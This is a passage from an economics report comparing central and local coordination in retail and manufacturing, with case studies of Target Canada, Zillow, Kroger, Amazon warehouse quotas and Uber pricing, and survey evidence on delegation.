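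It is much less clear that the internal market caused the bankruptcy. Sears had been losing customers to Walmart and specialist chains for decades. The recession began to hurt retailers just as the new structure took effect. Lampert also spent little on the stores while the company bought back billions of dollars of its own shares. The internal market probably did harm, but Sears might well have failed without it.

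Barnes & Noble, the American bookstore chain, also gave its stores more power, and it has done well. The investment firm Elliott bought the shrinking company in August 2019 and appointed James Daunt, who had already given store managers more say at the British chain Waterstones. Daunt let local staff choose more of their stock and displays. He also stopped selling publishers prominent positions in the stores. After years of closing more stores than it opened, the chain opened 57 in 2024 and planned dozens more for both 2025 and 2026.

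In car parts and groceries, algorithms did best with slow-moving products. Bookstores also sell thousands of titles slowly, but a bookseller can create demand by putting a favorite novel on the front table, whereas a display will not persuade a driver to buy an alternator. A forecast from past sales therefore misses part of what local bookstore staff contribute.

The change in who chooses the books explains only part of the recovery. Under the old system, publishers' money influenced what stores displayed, so local staff replaced a central plan that was already distorted. Daunt also refurbished stores while they were closed during the pandemic. People bought more books in that period, and readers on TikTok later turned many older novels into bestsellers. Borders, the chain's biggest rival, had closed in 2011. The number of new stores is an indirect measure of how well existing stores choose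 their books, because it also depends on rents and on Elliott's willingness to invest.

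## Statistics on delegation, computing and firm size

Sears and Barnes & Noble each changed many things at once, and two companies aren't enough to establish what usually happens. Surveys of thousands of firms can at least show who makes decisions in most of them and whether firms that delegate differ in computing, size or growth.

### How researchers measure delegation

Organization charts rarely show whether a factory manager can buy a machine without asking headquarters, so economists have asked the managers. In the summer of 2006, interviewers from the London School of Economics telephoned plant managers at more than 4,000 manufacturing firms in Europe, Asia and the United States. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) uses the answers from about 1,000 European and American firms for which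 data on computer systems were also available.

The interviewers asked how much a manager could invest without approval from headquarters. They also asked who decided in practice about hiring a permanent worker, introducing a product, and sales and marketing, and scored these three answers from 1 (headquarters decides everything) to 5 (the plant manager does). The researchers expressed each of the four answers in standard deviations above or below its average, took the mean, and rescaled that mean in the same way. A firm with a combined score of 1 delegates more than roughly five firms out of six.

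The managers didn't know that the interviewers were scoring them, and the interviewers didn't know how well the firm was doing. This made it harder for either group to fit the answers to an idea of what makes firms succeed.

The U.S. Census Bureau mailed similar questions to American factories in a survey for 2010, adding some on pay rises and product prices, and received 37,177 replies. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021) used both surveys in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*. They also checked the decentralization scores and found that plants in firms with higher scores differed more from one another in their hiring and products, as one would expect if the managers were really deciding for themselves.

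Both surveys cover factories, not shops. The telephone survey also excluded firms with more than 5,000 employees, so it has no data on companies as large as Walmart. Neither survey included a question about who decides how much stock to order, the decision retailers most often hand to an algorithm.

### Two kinds of computing

Bloom and colleagues began with a theory of hierarchy that one of them, Luis Garicano, had published in 2000. In this theory, a plant manager can either learn to make a certain type of decision or ask headquarters each time it comes up. In a simplified version, learning costs *a* per year and each question costs *h*, so learning is worthwhile if the decision comes up more than *a/h* times a year.

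Suppose learning to make a decision costs a manager $1,000 and asking headquarters costs $50 each time. The manager should learn to make any decision that comes up more than 20 times a year and refer the rarer ones to headquarters. If a better connection cuts the cost of asking to $10, only decisions that come up more than 100 times a year are worth learning, and headquarters decides more. If software instead cuts the cost of learning to $200, the threshold falls to four times a year, and the manager decides more.

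The researchers therefore expected information technology and communication technology to have opposite effects. They looked at enterprise resource planning (ERP) software as the information technology and intranets as the communication technology. ERP software records a company's orders, stocks, machine failures and finances in one shared system, and intranets are private data links between a company's sites.

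Firms with ERP, a single company-wide database, scored about 0.19 standard deviations higher on delegation to plant managers, while firms with intranets scored about 0.19 lower. The two differences would roughly cancel out in a firm with both. Computers per worker made no clear difference, which fits the theory, since a computer makes it easier both to learn an answer and to ask someone for it.

Factory workers also had more say over their tasks and the pace of work where they had software for designing parts and running machines. Intranets seemed to reduce workers' say, but this result could be due to chance.

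These effects are small. Raising the share of firms with ERP from 34% to about 54% would increase average delegation by 0.038 standard deviations, which a typical plant manager would hardly notice. Bloom and colleagues consider the increase substantial because matching it would take a 38% rise in the share of workers with college degrees.

Firms that already delegate may also be more likely to buy ERP. To address this, the study used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the largest ERP vendor, SAP, has its headquarters. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to adopt ERP, and there is no obvious other way that distance would affect delegation. The estimated effect was about ten times as large as the first estimate, but so imprecise that it was only weakly significant. The two methods agree on the direction of the effect, but its size is very uncertain.

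The data on technology end in 2006. ERP software then mostly gave managers information, whereas replenishment software now also makes the decision. AI could lower both costs in the theory, because it can advise plant managers and also inform headquarters about every plant. Whether it moves decisions to plants or to headquarters would then depend on which cost falls faster.

### Delegation in a recession

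When a slump hit the American chemical company DuPont in 1920–21, its managers argued for months about how to respond. One wanted to appoint a "dictator" with full authority. Another wanted each product division to control its own business, and the company adopted his plan. Aghion and colleagues use this story to introduce the question of whether central or local control works better in a crisis. Headquarters may be better at tough decisions such as layoffs, which local managers tend to resist. But conditions change quickly in a crisis, so local managers' knowledge becomes more valuable.

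Few firms foresaw the recession of 2007–2009, and firms change their structure slowly, so most entered it with the degree of delegation they already had. The researchers used the recession as a test, grouping firms by whether their industry's exports had fallen and whether they had delegated more than average in 2006.

Where exports had fallen, sales shrank by 11.8% a year at the more centralized firms and by 8.2% at the more decentralized ones. Where exports had held up, there was almost no difference. Among about 8,800 American factories in the Census data, the equivalent gap was 3.5 percentage points, close to the 3.6-point gap above even though the survey was separate and used a different method. Decentralized firms also did better on productivity, so they weren't simply keeping up sales by sacrificing efficiency.

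To find out why, Aghion and colleagues measured how many products the factories in each industry had added or dropped. Decentralized factories did better where this turnover had risen most. Once they controlled for turnover, the link with falling exports shrank by about a quarter and was no longer statistically significant. This supports Hayek's view that the "man on the spot" matters most when circumstances change.

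Aghion and colleagues also found that delegation went with faster growth during the crisis when they compared plants of the same company that had different degrees of delegation. Decentralized firms had not been growing faster before the crisis. Both findings suggest that the pattern doesn't arise simply because better firms delegate more. The growth gap opened in 2008 and closed after about five years. Aghion and colleagues say that decentralization isn't always best, and they estimate that it went with faster growth only in industries where exports grew by less than 8%. About two-thirds of the firms in the telephone survey were in such industries after the crisis began, compared with 12% before it.

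The recession result is better evidence about central managers than about central algorithms, because few of the centralized manufacturers of 2008 could have had software like Alibaba's. It need not conflict with Alibaba's contest during the pandemic, in which algorithms coped with disruption better than human buyers did, since those buyers were making central decisions too.

### One price for every store

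Modern retail chains have detailed sales records from every store, so they can account for local differences more easily than DuPont's executives could. Yet DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, even though those stores face very different customers and competitors. They estimate that the median chain gives up $16 million of profit a year by not setting the most profitable prices for each store.

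An example shows why a chain might accept this. A product costs the chain $2. At a price of *p* dollars, a store in a richer area sells 100 − 10*p* units and a store in a poorer area sells 120 − 15*p*. The most profitable single price for both stores is $5.40.

| | Best price for this store | Profit at that price | Profit at $5.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer area | $6.00 | $160.00 | $156.40 |
| Poorer area | $5.00 | $135.00 | $132.60 |
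| Both stores | | $295.00 | $289.00 |

The single price costs the chain only 2% of its profit, because a price slightly above or below the best one earns nearly as much. The single price affects customers in the poorer area more, since they pay 40 cents extra.

Uniform pricing has several possible explanations, with different implications for central coordination. DellaVigna and Gentzkow emphasize two that retailers often mention, managerial inertia and concern about the brand's image. If inertia is the reason, headquarters is failing to use information it already has. If customers would resent paying more than people across town, a single price may be sensible and worth more than the profit estimate suggests.

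Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Lin (2019), in *Prices and Promotions in U.S. Retail Markets*, studied close to 50,000 products in 17,184 stores and offer another explanation for uniform pricing. They found it hard to measure precisely how customers in any one store respond to prices, so managers may reasonably think that tailoring prices to each store isn't feasible. They also note that chains may compete less fiercely with one another when they commit to uniform prices, which would benefit the chains and hurt shoppers.

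The $16 million estimate of what uniform prices cost is also in doubt, because Bray and colleagues' grocery experiment found that ordinary supermarket data can't show how customers respond to prices. The finding that prices are uniform is much more reliable.

Uniform pricing is evidence only against crude central decisions, since a chain could correct it either by letting store managers set prices or by having a central algorithm calculate a different price for each store.

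### Factories that don't supply one another

Economists and critics of capitalism both tend to picture a big manufacturer as a chain of production under one owner, with a mine supplying a steel mill that supplies a car plant. If that were accurate, a large firm would look much like a small planned economy, because its managers would direct materials from stage to stage without buying and selling.

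*Vertical Integration and Input Flows* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson, 2014) uses data on American goods-producing industries to examine firms that own plants at successive stages of production, where one plant makes something that another could use. About half of the supplying plants reported no shipments to other plants in their own firm, so plants at both stages apparently traded with outside firms instead.

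The researchers think that firms own these plants mainly to share intangibles, such as management skill. They found that a plant starts to resemble its new owner's other plants after a takeover, which supports this view.

This weakens the conclusion people might draw from Simon's Martian, who sees large green areas of organization and takes them for planning. Two factories in the same green area may use no more of each other's materials than two unrelated factories do, though headquarters may still approve their investments or choose their products. Retail chains are different because they do move goods from their own warehouses to their own stores, even if other firms usually make those goods.

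### The growth of big retailers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that economic decisions are already becoming more centralized in much of the economy. One of their main examples is American retailing, where the combined market share of the four largest firms rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today.

Pardon the Disruption's *Retail's Great Concentration* cites an estimate by the National Retail Federation, a trade group, that the top ten retailers together have 35–40% of the market. If that estimate is right, that 40% can't be a share of all retail sales. It is probably an average across separate kinds of retailer, such as grocers and electronics chains. In food retailing, for example, the top four had 34% of sales in 2019, according to Western Livestock Journal's *Consolidation in the food industry over the decades*. The Packer's *Biggest retailers continue to gain market share*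 cites Agriculture Department figures showing that the top 20 grocers' share rose from 35% in 1990 to 65.1% in 2019.

Smith and Ocampo's *The Evolution of US Retail Concentration* (2025) used census data on the products that all American retailers sell, and found that retail concentration rose both nationally and locally. Most of the national increase came from chains entering new places.

Computers probably contributed to this. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and by 1991 a system generated each store's orders automatically. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used software to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite studies in which firms that invested more in information technology grew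 larger, much more in sales than in staff, and in which heavy spending on software predicted later gains in market share.

But big business was growing long before the computer. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2022), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, found that the largest American corporations' share of assets and sales has risen persistently for a century. The increase was stronger in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. Computing can't explain the first fifty years of this rise, though it may help explain the timing of the increase in retail.

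### Why size is a poor measure of central control

Market share doesn't show who inside a firm makes the decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples of Walmart and Mrs. Fields are about decisions, but most of their statistics measure firm size. In the telephone survey, larger firms and multinationals delegated more to their plant managers. This is partly because bigger plants have bigger investment budgets. But delegation may also help firms grow, because a chief executive who can trust the plant managers has time to run more plants.

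Amazon has grown through both central and distributed coordination. In his 2018 letter to shareholders, Jeff Bezos reported that independent sellers' share of the physical goods sold on Amazon had risen from 3% in 1999 to 58% in 2018. Amazon's quarterly results have since put their share of units at around 60%. These sellers choose their own goods, stock and prices, though under Amazon's rules. Amazon's revenue includes only the fees from these sales, so it understates how much trade passes through the site. Because most of the goods sold belong to independent sellers, Amazon's success is hard to attribute to central planning alone.

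A firm can also grow by taking business from others. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) reports that Walmart sold $10 million of goods in Independence, Iowa, in 1985, its first full year there, but the town's total retail sales rose by only $2.1 million. Most of Walmart's sales must have replaced sales at other local shops, and a dozen local businesses closed over the next four years. Lower prices may well have left shoppers better off, but Walmart's $10 million in sales doesn't measure that gain.

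Brynjolfsson and Benzell also have a small model in which central control really is more efficient, and even there the big firm's gain is misleading. A wholesaler and a shopkeeper each put effort into a business and split the revenue equally, because the wholesaler needs the shopkeeper's knowledge of local customers. Each of them works less than would be best for both, since half of any extra revenue goes to the other. Then new technology gives the wholesaler the shopkeeper's knowledge, and the wholesaler simply pays her for her work:

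| | Both have essential knowledge | Wholesaler has all the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler's gain after the cost of effort | 3 | 8 |
| Shopkeeper's gain after the cost of effort | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 8 |

The total rises by a third, but the wholesaler's gain rises by 167%, because most of that increase comes from the shopkeeper. An outsider who saw only the wholesaler's accounts would greatly overestimate the overall improvement. The model also assumes that the wholesaler can specify exactly how hard the shopkeeper should work, which a real company often can't do.

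Reverse causation is a further problem with the link between firm size and computing, including AI, since big firms can more easily afford expensive systems. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that about 55% of large EU enterprises used AI in 2025, compared with about 17% of small ones. This gap doesn't show that AI made firms large. It also doesn't show whether firms use AI to help local managers or to make decisions for them, because a firm counts as an AI user either way.

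The surveys that cover who makes decisions within firms, at least those behind the results on ERP and the recession, date from 2006 and 2010, long before current AI. In September 2025, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig listed the effect of AI adoption on who makes these decisions as a question for further research.

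## Records of planning failures and of algorithmic management

Surveys of thousands of firms show what is typical, but not how a particular plan goes wrong. Failure records give that detail, but only for a few firms, which got attention because something unusual happened to them.

Records of failure can show how central coordination breaks down, but not how often, or whether it does so more than local coordination, because the failures of central planners are probably more likely to be reported. Suppose 1,000 retail chains order their stock centrally and 20 go bankrupt, while another 1,000 leave ordering to their stores and 40 go bankrupt. If reporters covered half of the central planners' bankruptcies, because those chains tend to be large and famous, and one in forty of the others, newspaper readers would hear of ten failures of central ordering and one of local ordering, although the chains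 that ordered locally failed twice as often. A shopkeeper who orders too much milk every week eventually closes without an investigation, and a program that orders the right amount every night for ten years also goes unreported.

People also use the word "failure" for different things. A plan can miss its own goal, so that shelves are empty. It can meet its goal by shifting burdens onto people whose interests the goal leaves out, usually workers. Or the people who are supposed to carry it out can get around it, and headquarters may then not know how well it is working.

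### False data at Target Canada

In 2011 the American retailer Target paid $1.8 billion for the leases of Zellers, a Canadian discount chain, and planned to open 124 stores by the end of 2013. In January 2015 it decided to leave the country. It closed 133 stores, about 17,600 people lost their jobs, and the company wrote off $5.4 billion, according to Fortune (2015).

Castaldo's *The Last Days of Target* draws on interviews with close to 30 former employees. Target had to enter details of about 75,000 products into new software before the stores opened. A single product could need dozens of entries, such as its dimensions, its bar code and how many fit in a case. Assistants straight out of school did much of this work, getting the details from suppliers on a rigid schedule. They entered inches as centimeters, mixed up width and length, and sometimes used the wrong currency. A team that investigated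 estimated that the data was accurate about 30% of the time, compared with 98% to 99% at Target in the United States.

One wrong entry could hold up a whole shipment. In Castaldo's example, an employee enters an order for 1,000 toothbrushes as ten boxes of 100, but the supplier sends four boxes of 250. The warehouse software has no record of a shipment like that, so nobody can process it, and the toothbrushes go into a "problem area" while the stores run out.

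Target's three Canadian warehouses were soon overflowing while customers complained about empty shelves. The forecasting software needed years of sales history, which a new chain didn't have, so buyers relied on projections from the American headquarters. The projections were made as if the new stores were already established, so Target ordered far too much. The replenishment system also needed the exact size of every product and shelf. Many of these figures were wrong, so Target's Canadian president switched the system off, and employees had to walk around the stores checking each shelf.

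Store staff could see which products were missing, but headquarters' software often showed them as in stock, and angry staff telephoned to ask where they were. This is a good example of Hayek's local knowledge, which Target had no quick way to use. Target also did poorly when it relied on people on the spot, and Castaldo describes the manual checks as laborious and full of errors.

Target also planned centrally in the United States, where its data was good, so this was not a failure of central planning in general. Centralization mattered mainly because it spread each mistake further. A store manager who measures a shelf wrongly has one badly stocked shelf, while a wrong entry in a central database affects every store. Corrections spread just as widely. In 2014 Target added a check that blocked orders with obvious errors, such as a bar code one digit short, which greatly improved the data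 for the whole chain.

By the end of 2014 the shelves were much fuller, but there were still too few customers. Bad first impressions probably explain part of this. Fortune lists poor store locations first among the causes of failure. When an employee asked what the company should have done differently, Target's chief executive said he would have renegotiated the lease deal. That deal also caused the rush to open stores, since a slower opening would have left Target paying rent on closed ones.

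### Zillow's price forecasts

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to resell them. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes, sold only 3,032 and lost about $304 million on the program, according to Michigan Public (2021). It had paid more for the homes than it now expected to sell them for. That November it closed the business and announced it would cut a quarter of its more than 6,400 employees.

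Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices" for the end of the company's home buying business (Zillow, 2021). ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* adds that the company found it too hard to forecast prices six months ahead and that the business would have needed too much capital.

Forecasting errors are especially expensive for a company that buys from people who know more than it does. Suppose Zillow estimates the values of 100 homes, each worth $300,000, and offers the owners those amounts. Half of the estimates are $15,000 too high and half are $15,000 too low. If the owners know what their homes are worth, those with low offers refuse and those with high offers accept. Zillow then buys 50 homes and overpays by $15,000 for each, a total of $750,000, even though its estimates were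 right on average.

Sellers could spot Zillow's pricing mistakes because they had local knowledge, such as whether the basement floods, and they profited by keeping it to themselves. Amazon doesn't face this problem when it forecasts demand for kettles, because its mistakes don't affect which customers want one.

It is unknown how much of Zillow's loss came from well-informed sellers, and a sudden change in the housing market would have hurt it even without them. Ordinary home buyers also misjudge prices, but each buys one home and makes separate mistakes, whereas a single forecast used for thousands of purchases can be wrong in the same direction everywhere. Zillow made this worse by buying more than three homes for every one it sold, so it had few sales to show that its prices were too high.

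### Warehouses in the wrong place

Kroger, one of the largest American supermarket chains, partnered in 2018 with Ocado, a British online grocer that sells its warehouse technology to other retailers. Robots in large warehouses would pack online orders, and vans would deliver them. In November 2025 Kroger decided to close three of these warehouses, in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida. Kroger (2025) put the related charges at about $2.6 billion in its press release. According to Chain Store Age, Kroger also dropped a planned site in North Carolina and agreed to pay Ocado $350 million, while five warehouses stayed open.

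Ken Fenyo, a former Kroger executive, told Grocery Dive (2025) that a key mistake was putting the warehouses outside cities, where too few people ordered and the vans had to drive too far. An automated warehouse costs nearly as much to run half empty as full. If one costs $60 million a year, for example, each order has to cover $15 of that at 4 million orders a year and $40 at 1.5 million.

The technology works well for Ocado in Britain. In the United States, customers cared more about speed, and services such as Instacart and DoorDash could deliver quickly from existing shops. An analyst quoted by Mistry in *Kroger to close three automated delivery fulfillment sites, incur $2.6 billion charge* also points out that the high demand of the pandemic did not last. Kroger's online sales kept growing, and in nearly every quarter since early 2022 they grew faster than sales in its established stores,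 but Supply Chain Dive reports that the online business still lost money.

This is weak evidence about algorithms, because nothing in these accounts suggests that software chose the sites. It bears more on the question Mises thought Lange had avoided, which was how planners would decide whether to build a factory. Kroger's executives made the wrong decision even though they had all the prices of a market economy to guide them. But competitors had tried another method, and Kroger could see that it suited American customers. It paused the project in 2023 and later decided to rely more on its 2,700 supermarkets and on outside delivery companies. A planner with no competitors would have had more trouble finding out that a better method existed.

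The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In June, Retail Gazette's *Ocado faces investor pressure as tech growth dream falters* (2026) reported growing doubts among investors about the returns on Ocado's technology. In August, Ocado and the retailer Lotte opened their first automated warehouse in South Korea (Peachey, 2026, *Ocado and Lotte launch automated fulfilment centre in South Korea*). In October, ynet's *הרובוטים של וולמארט לא מצליחים להרים שק מזון לכלבים* (2026) reported that Walmart was investing heavily in automating its logistics, but its robots were failing at simple tasks such as taking items out of boxes and handling heavy goods. These are failures in carrying out a plan, and the software that decides where goods should go may be working well.

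### Stores that hoard

Stores that share a warehouse can undermine a plan even when its data is good. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) describes how managers at Procter & Gamble looked into orders for Pampers diapers. Sales in shops varied only moderately, but distributors' orders varied much more. One suspected cause of this pattern, called the bullwhip effect, was that buyers order extra when they expect a shortage.

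Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, found hard evidence of this in the records of a large Chinese supermarket chain. Their data covered 73 very large stores supplied by one warehouse near Shanghai from 2011 to 2014. Every morning, software recommended how much of each product a store should order. Employees known as directors, each responsible for one or two types of product, then changed about 10% of the recommendations. The directors could see on their screens how much stock the warehouse had left, which the software did not take into account.

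| Warehouse's stock of a product | Chance that a store orders it on a given day | Share of orders that the warehouse fills |
|---|---|---|
| In its lowest tenth | 12.8% | 36% |
| Higher than that | 9.6% | 95% |

Stores were almost a third more likely to order a product when the warehouse was running out of it. Of the 61 stores with enough data, 60 behaved this way. Bray and colleagues interviewed two store managers, and both readily admitted doing this. They thought a manager who ignored the warehouse's stock would be negligent.

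The paper compares this to a run on a bank and includes a simple model of how one starts. A store doesn't know when a product will go out of fashion. If it expects *m* more customers before then, the chance that at least *k* of them come is

(m / (1 + m))^k

Suppose *m* is 4, and a missed sale costs the store as much as an unsold item. The store should then stock another item only if it has at least a 50% chance of selling it. The third item has a 51% chance and the fourth has a 41% chance, so a store that may never get another delivery should stock three.

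As long as the warehouse is well stocked, each store can keep just one item on the shelf and reorder whenever it sells. But each store knows that each of the others would want two more if it feared a shortage. For 73 stores, that makes 146 items. When the warehouse's stock falls to 146, every store orders two more at once and the warehouse is empty. Nobody has lied, and each store has acted sensibly given what the others were doing. But a store that sells out now can't get an item sitting unsold in another.

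Soviet factory managers had the same motive. They hoarded materials because they couldn't count on the next delivery, and they asked for more than they needed because they expected planners to cut their requests. The supermarket chain's rules removed the reason to exaggerate orders but not the reason to hoard. The warehouse filled orders in the sequence they arrived, nearly always in full or not at all, so a store that ordered double would usually get double or nothing.

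The hoarding made the swings in shipments and orders 6% to 19% larger, depending on how Bray and colleagues measured them. This was only a small part of the bullwhip effect. Most of the effect came from stores ordering whole boxes at a time, which is hard to avoid.

To estimate those figures, the researchers simulated what stores would do if they couldn't see the warehouse's stock, and they recommend hiding it. Unusually, central coordination would improve here if people on the spot knew less. But the chain hadn't tried this, and the simulation assumes that store directors would expect the average chance of a delivery, when real directors might telephone the warehouse. The company could instead charge stores an internal price that rises as stock runs low, as Amazon's software does for warehouse space, so that a store would order early only if it needed the product.

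This is the best documented of the planning failures here, because the data covers thousands of combinations of products and stores in ordinary years rather than one disaster. It also supports central ordering, because the harm came from letting each store's staff decide while paying them bonuses based on their own store's results.

### Software that manages people

Many companies also use software to plan their employees' work. This is algorithmic management, and it covers several tasks that used to belong to a supervisor:

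- **Shifts.** The software forecasts how busy a store will be in each hour and schedules just enough staff. When the forecast changes, the shifts may change too.
- **Targets.** It sets how many items a worker should handle in an hour and counts them as she works.
- **Pay.** On some platforms it calculates a separate price for each job, and the worker may not know how.
- **Penalties.** It flags workers who fall behind and may begin the disciplinary process.

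The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). About 90% of the American firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average was nearly 80% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and the figure for Japan was about 40%. These figures include fairly simple tools, so they don't mean that software runs most American workplaces.

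Most of the managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but more than a quarter said it was unclear who was accountable when a tool made a mistake. About as many said they couldn't easily follow the tool's logic, or that it didn't protect workers' health well enough. The survey covered only managers, and the people they manage might have been less satisfied.

### Steadier shifts at the Gap

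Retailers save on wages by matching staff closely to expected customers, but their employees' hours then vary from day to day and week to week. Soon's *What Happened When a Retailer Randomized Stable Scheduling?* (2026) describes an experiment at the Gap, an American clothing chain that let researchers test whether this practice was worthwhile. Between November 2015 and August 2016, they randomly assigned steadier schedules among 28 of its stores. The changes included more regular start and finish times, more similar shifts from week to week, and an app for swapping shifts.

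Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022) reported that sales rose by 3.3% and the stores used 1.8% less labor, so productivity rose by 5.1%. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* attributes the gains to more effort and less lateness.

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, an early report by Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), gave more striking figures. Bauld (2018) reported a 7% rise in median sales. The later sales estimate is less than half that and is safer to use, although the productivity figure hardly changed.

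The trial covered only 28 stores in one chain, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers also introduced several changes together, and nobody can say which ones mattered. The Gap had already promised all its stores two weeks' notice of shifts and an end to on-call work, in which employees must keep a day free without knowing whether they will work. The trial therefore measured only the benefit of changes beyond these.

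The trial still shows that a plan can burden workers and miss its own goal as a result. Scheduling software can measure the wages saved by cutting an hour on a quiet afternoon much more easily than the effort lost when an employee is tired of rearranging her childcare. A program that leaves out this lost effort will cut too many hours. The trial did not compare central with local scheduling, but one of its changes let employees swap shifts among themselves, which gave them a small say in scheduling that they had not had before.

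### Speed and injuries at Amazon

In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee, chaired by Bernie Sanders, published *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*. They had spent eighteen months investigating Amazon's warehouses and interviewed 135 people.

Workers described several kinds of targets. Those picking from robotic shelves had to pick as many as 450 items an hour. One packing job required 600 packages an hour, or one every six seconds, which comes to 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break. Some screens show the seconds since the last scan, and one worker had to average 13 seconds or less between scans, including trips to the restroom. Amazon also tracks workers' idle time. When workers can't keep up, automated systems start disciplinary procedures that can end in dismissal.

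The committee's staff calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and found that in each of the past seven years Amazon's workers had been nearly twice as likely to be injured as those at other companies' warehouses. The two figures are consistent because Amazon is a large enough part of the industry that its own injuries raise the average. If it did half of the industry's work and had 1.9 times the injury rate of everyone else, its rate would be only 31% above the average.

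The most serious allegation is that Amazon rejected safety measures supported by its own research. During the pandemic the company temporarily stopped disciplining workers for being too slow and gave them more time off. An internal team, Project Soteria, found that both changes lowered the risk of injury and asked to make them permanent. Senior leaders refused, worrying about "negatively impacting rate/productivity and the ability to deliver on time to customers". Another team, Project Elderwand, worked out how many times a shift a worker could repeat the picking movement before the risk of back injury rose. Amazon tested how a limit would affect customers and decided not to impose one.

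Amazon rejected the findings. Its reply makes several points that deserve an answer:

- Recordable injuries per worker fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023, and injuries serious enough to cost a day of work fell by 75%, while deliveries became faster. Amazon says that the speed comes from keeping products closer to customers.
- The right comparison for its warehouses is with those of employers that have more than 1,000 workers, because the Amazon buildings in question have 1,400 on average.
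- Amazon's own economists judged Project Soteria to be flawed. A judge in Washington state heard six weeks of testimony and ruled that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous, and an appeal upheld the ruling.
- The Elderwand pilot tested forced breaks, which turned out not to work.

Amazon is right that fast delivery doesn't require fast workers. Its division of the country into regions, for example, cut the distance that packages travel. But the fall in injuries doesn't show whether the targets cause some of the remaining ones. Injuries could have fallen because of better equipment and fallen further if the work had been slower. The comparison with very large warehouses is also less fair than it sounds, because many of the country's biggest are probably Amazon's.

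The committee's evidence also has weaknesses. Workers who contact a Senate committee are more likely to have had bad experiences, though this doesn't affect the injury statistics. The pandemic changed much more than Amazon's disciplinary policy, so Project Soteria could not easily isolate the effect of either change. The state's evidence of danger also failed to persuade a judge who heard both sides, though the ruling doesn't show that the pace was safe.

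A randomized trial would be far more convincing than any of this evidence. Amazon could test lower targets as it tests its ordering rules, by randomly assigning them to some warehouses and counting injuries, but neither the committee nor Amazon cites such a trial.

Amazon also says that its expectations are reasonable because it bases them on what the team at each site achieves. This method can push the targets upward. If everyone works faster to avoid being among the slowest, the team achieves more, and the next target can rise. Soviet factories had the same problem. Planners tended to raise the target of any factory that beat it, so sensible managers learned not to exceed their targets by much. It is harder for Amazon workers to hold back together, since managers in some warehouses rank them against one another.

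If the committee is right, Amazon's plan met its own goal but harmed some of its workers. The committee also reported a simpler failure, in which Amazon dismissed injured workers who were on approved medical leave, often because of errors in its time-tracking systems. Target's problem with its toothbrushes also came from system errors, but at Amazon the errors caused people to lose their income.

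### Uber's share of the fare

Uber's software sets both what the rider pays and what the driver gets. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 1.5 million trips, shared by 258 drivers in Britain, to compare trips before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing there in 2023. Uber had taken a fixed share of each fare, but after the change its share varied from trip to trip.

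Drivers' hourly pay fell after the change, and they spent more time waiting for trips. Uber's typical share of the fare rose from about 25% to about 29%. Pay also became harder to predict and more unequal among drivers.

The British records come closer than Cramer and Krueger's figures to showing who gains from Uber's software, and they suggest that drivers lost out. But the drivers volunteered for the study, so they may not be typical, and the study compares two periods without a control group. If more people had signed up to drive between the two periods, each driver would have waited longer and earned less under any pricing system. An increase in drivers wouldn't explain why Uber kept a larger share of each fare, which is the strongest sign that the new system shifted money from drivers to the company.

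Hiding how the fare is split may not even help the platform, if Lyft's experience with guaranteeing drivers a visible share is a guide.

### Getting around the software

People who dislike a plan often find a way around it. The company could at least see when car owners cancelled bookings or buyers vetoed the software's choices. Evasion does more harm when it puts false information into the system.

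Amazon workers told the Senate committee's staff that they regularly skipped safety procedures to meet their targets, such as using ladders properly or asking for help with heavy items. The company had rules about both safety and speed, but its computers measured only speed, so a manager looking at the screen could see that a worker was on target but not how she was doing the work.

Evading the system sometimes helps in the short term. When Target Canada's warehouse software expected a crate of twelve boxes of paper towels and the crate held only ten, workers sometimes cut it open, added two boxes and taped it shut. This let them ship the towels to a store, but it also hid the wrong entry from the people who could have corrected it.

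Target's headquarters judged its business analysts by the percentage of their products that were in stock, and a low figure could bring a phone call from a vice-president. Some analysts found that if they switched off automatic replenishment for a product, the system wouldn't report it as out of stock. Doing so improved their figures, but it also stopped the warehouses from sending the product to stores that had run out. Two people who helped uncover this thought some cases may have been honest mistakes, since the software was new to everybody.

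When a new president, Mark Schindele, learned of this in 2014, he ordered the replenishment function fully switched on, and headquarters saw for the first time how little its stores had in stock. A team then built a tool that showed when anyone switched the function off and whether there was a good reason, such as a seasonal product. For some products, the company took the controls away from the analysts.

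## Simulated economies and teams of AI agents

Nobody knows exactly how much harm Target's ordering system did in Canada, because the company can't repeat its opening there with a different one. Researchers can rerun a simulated economy or a team of AI agents repeatedly and change only who makes the decisions. AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out a task step by step with tools such as a search engine.

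### A planner against two simulated markets

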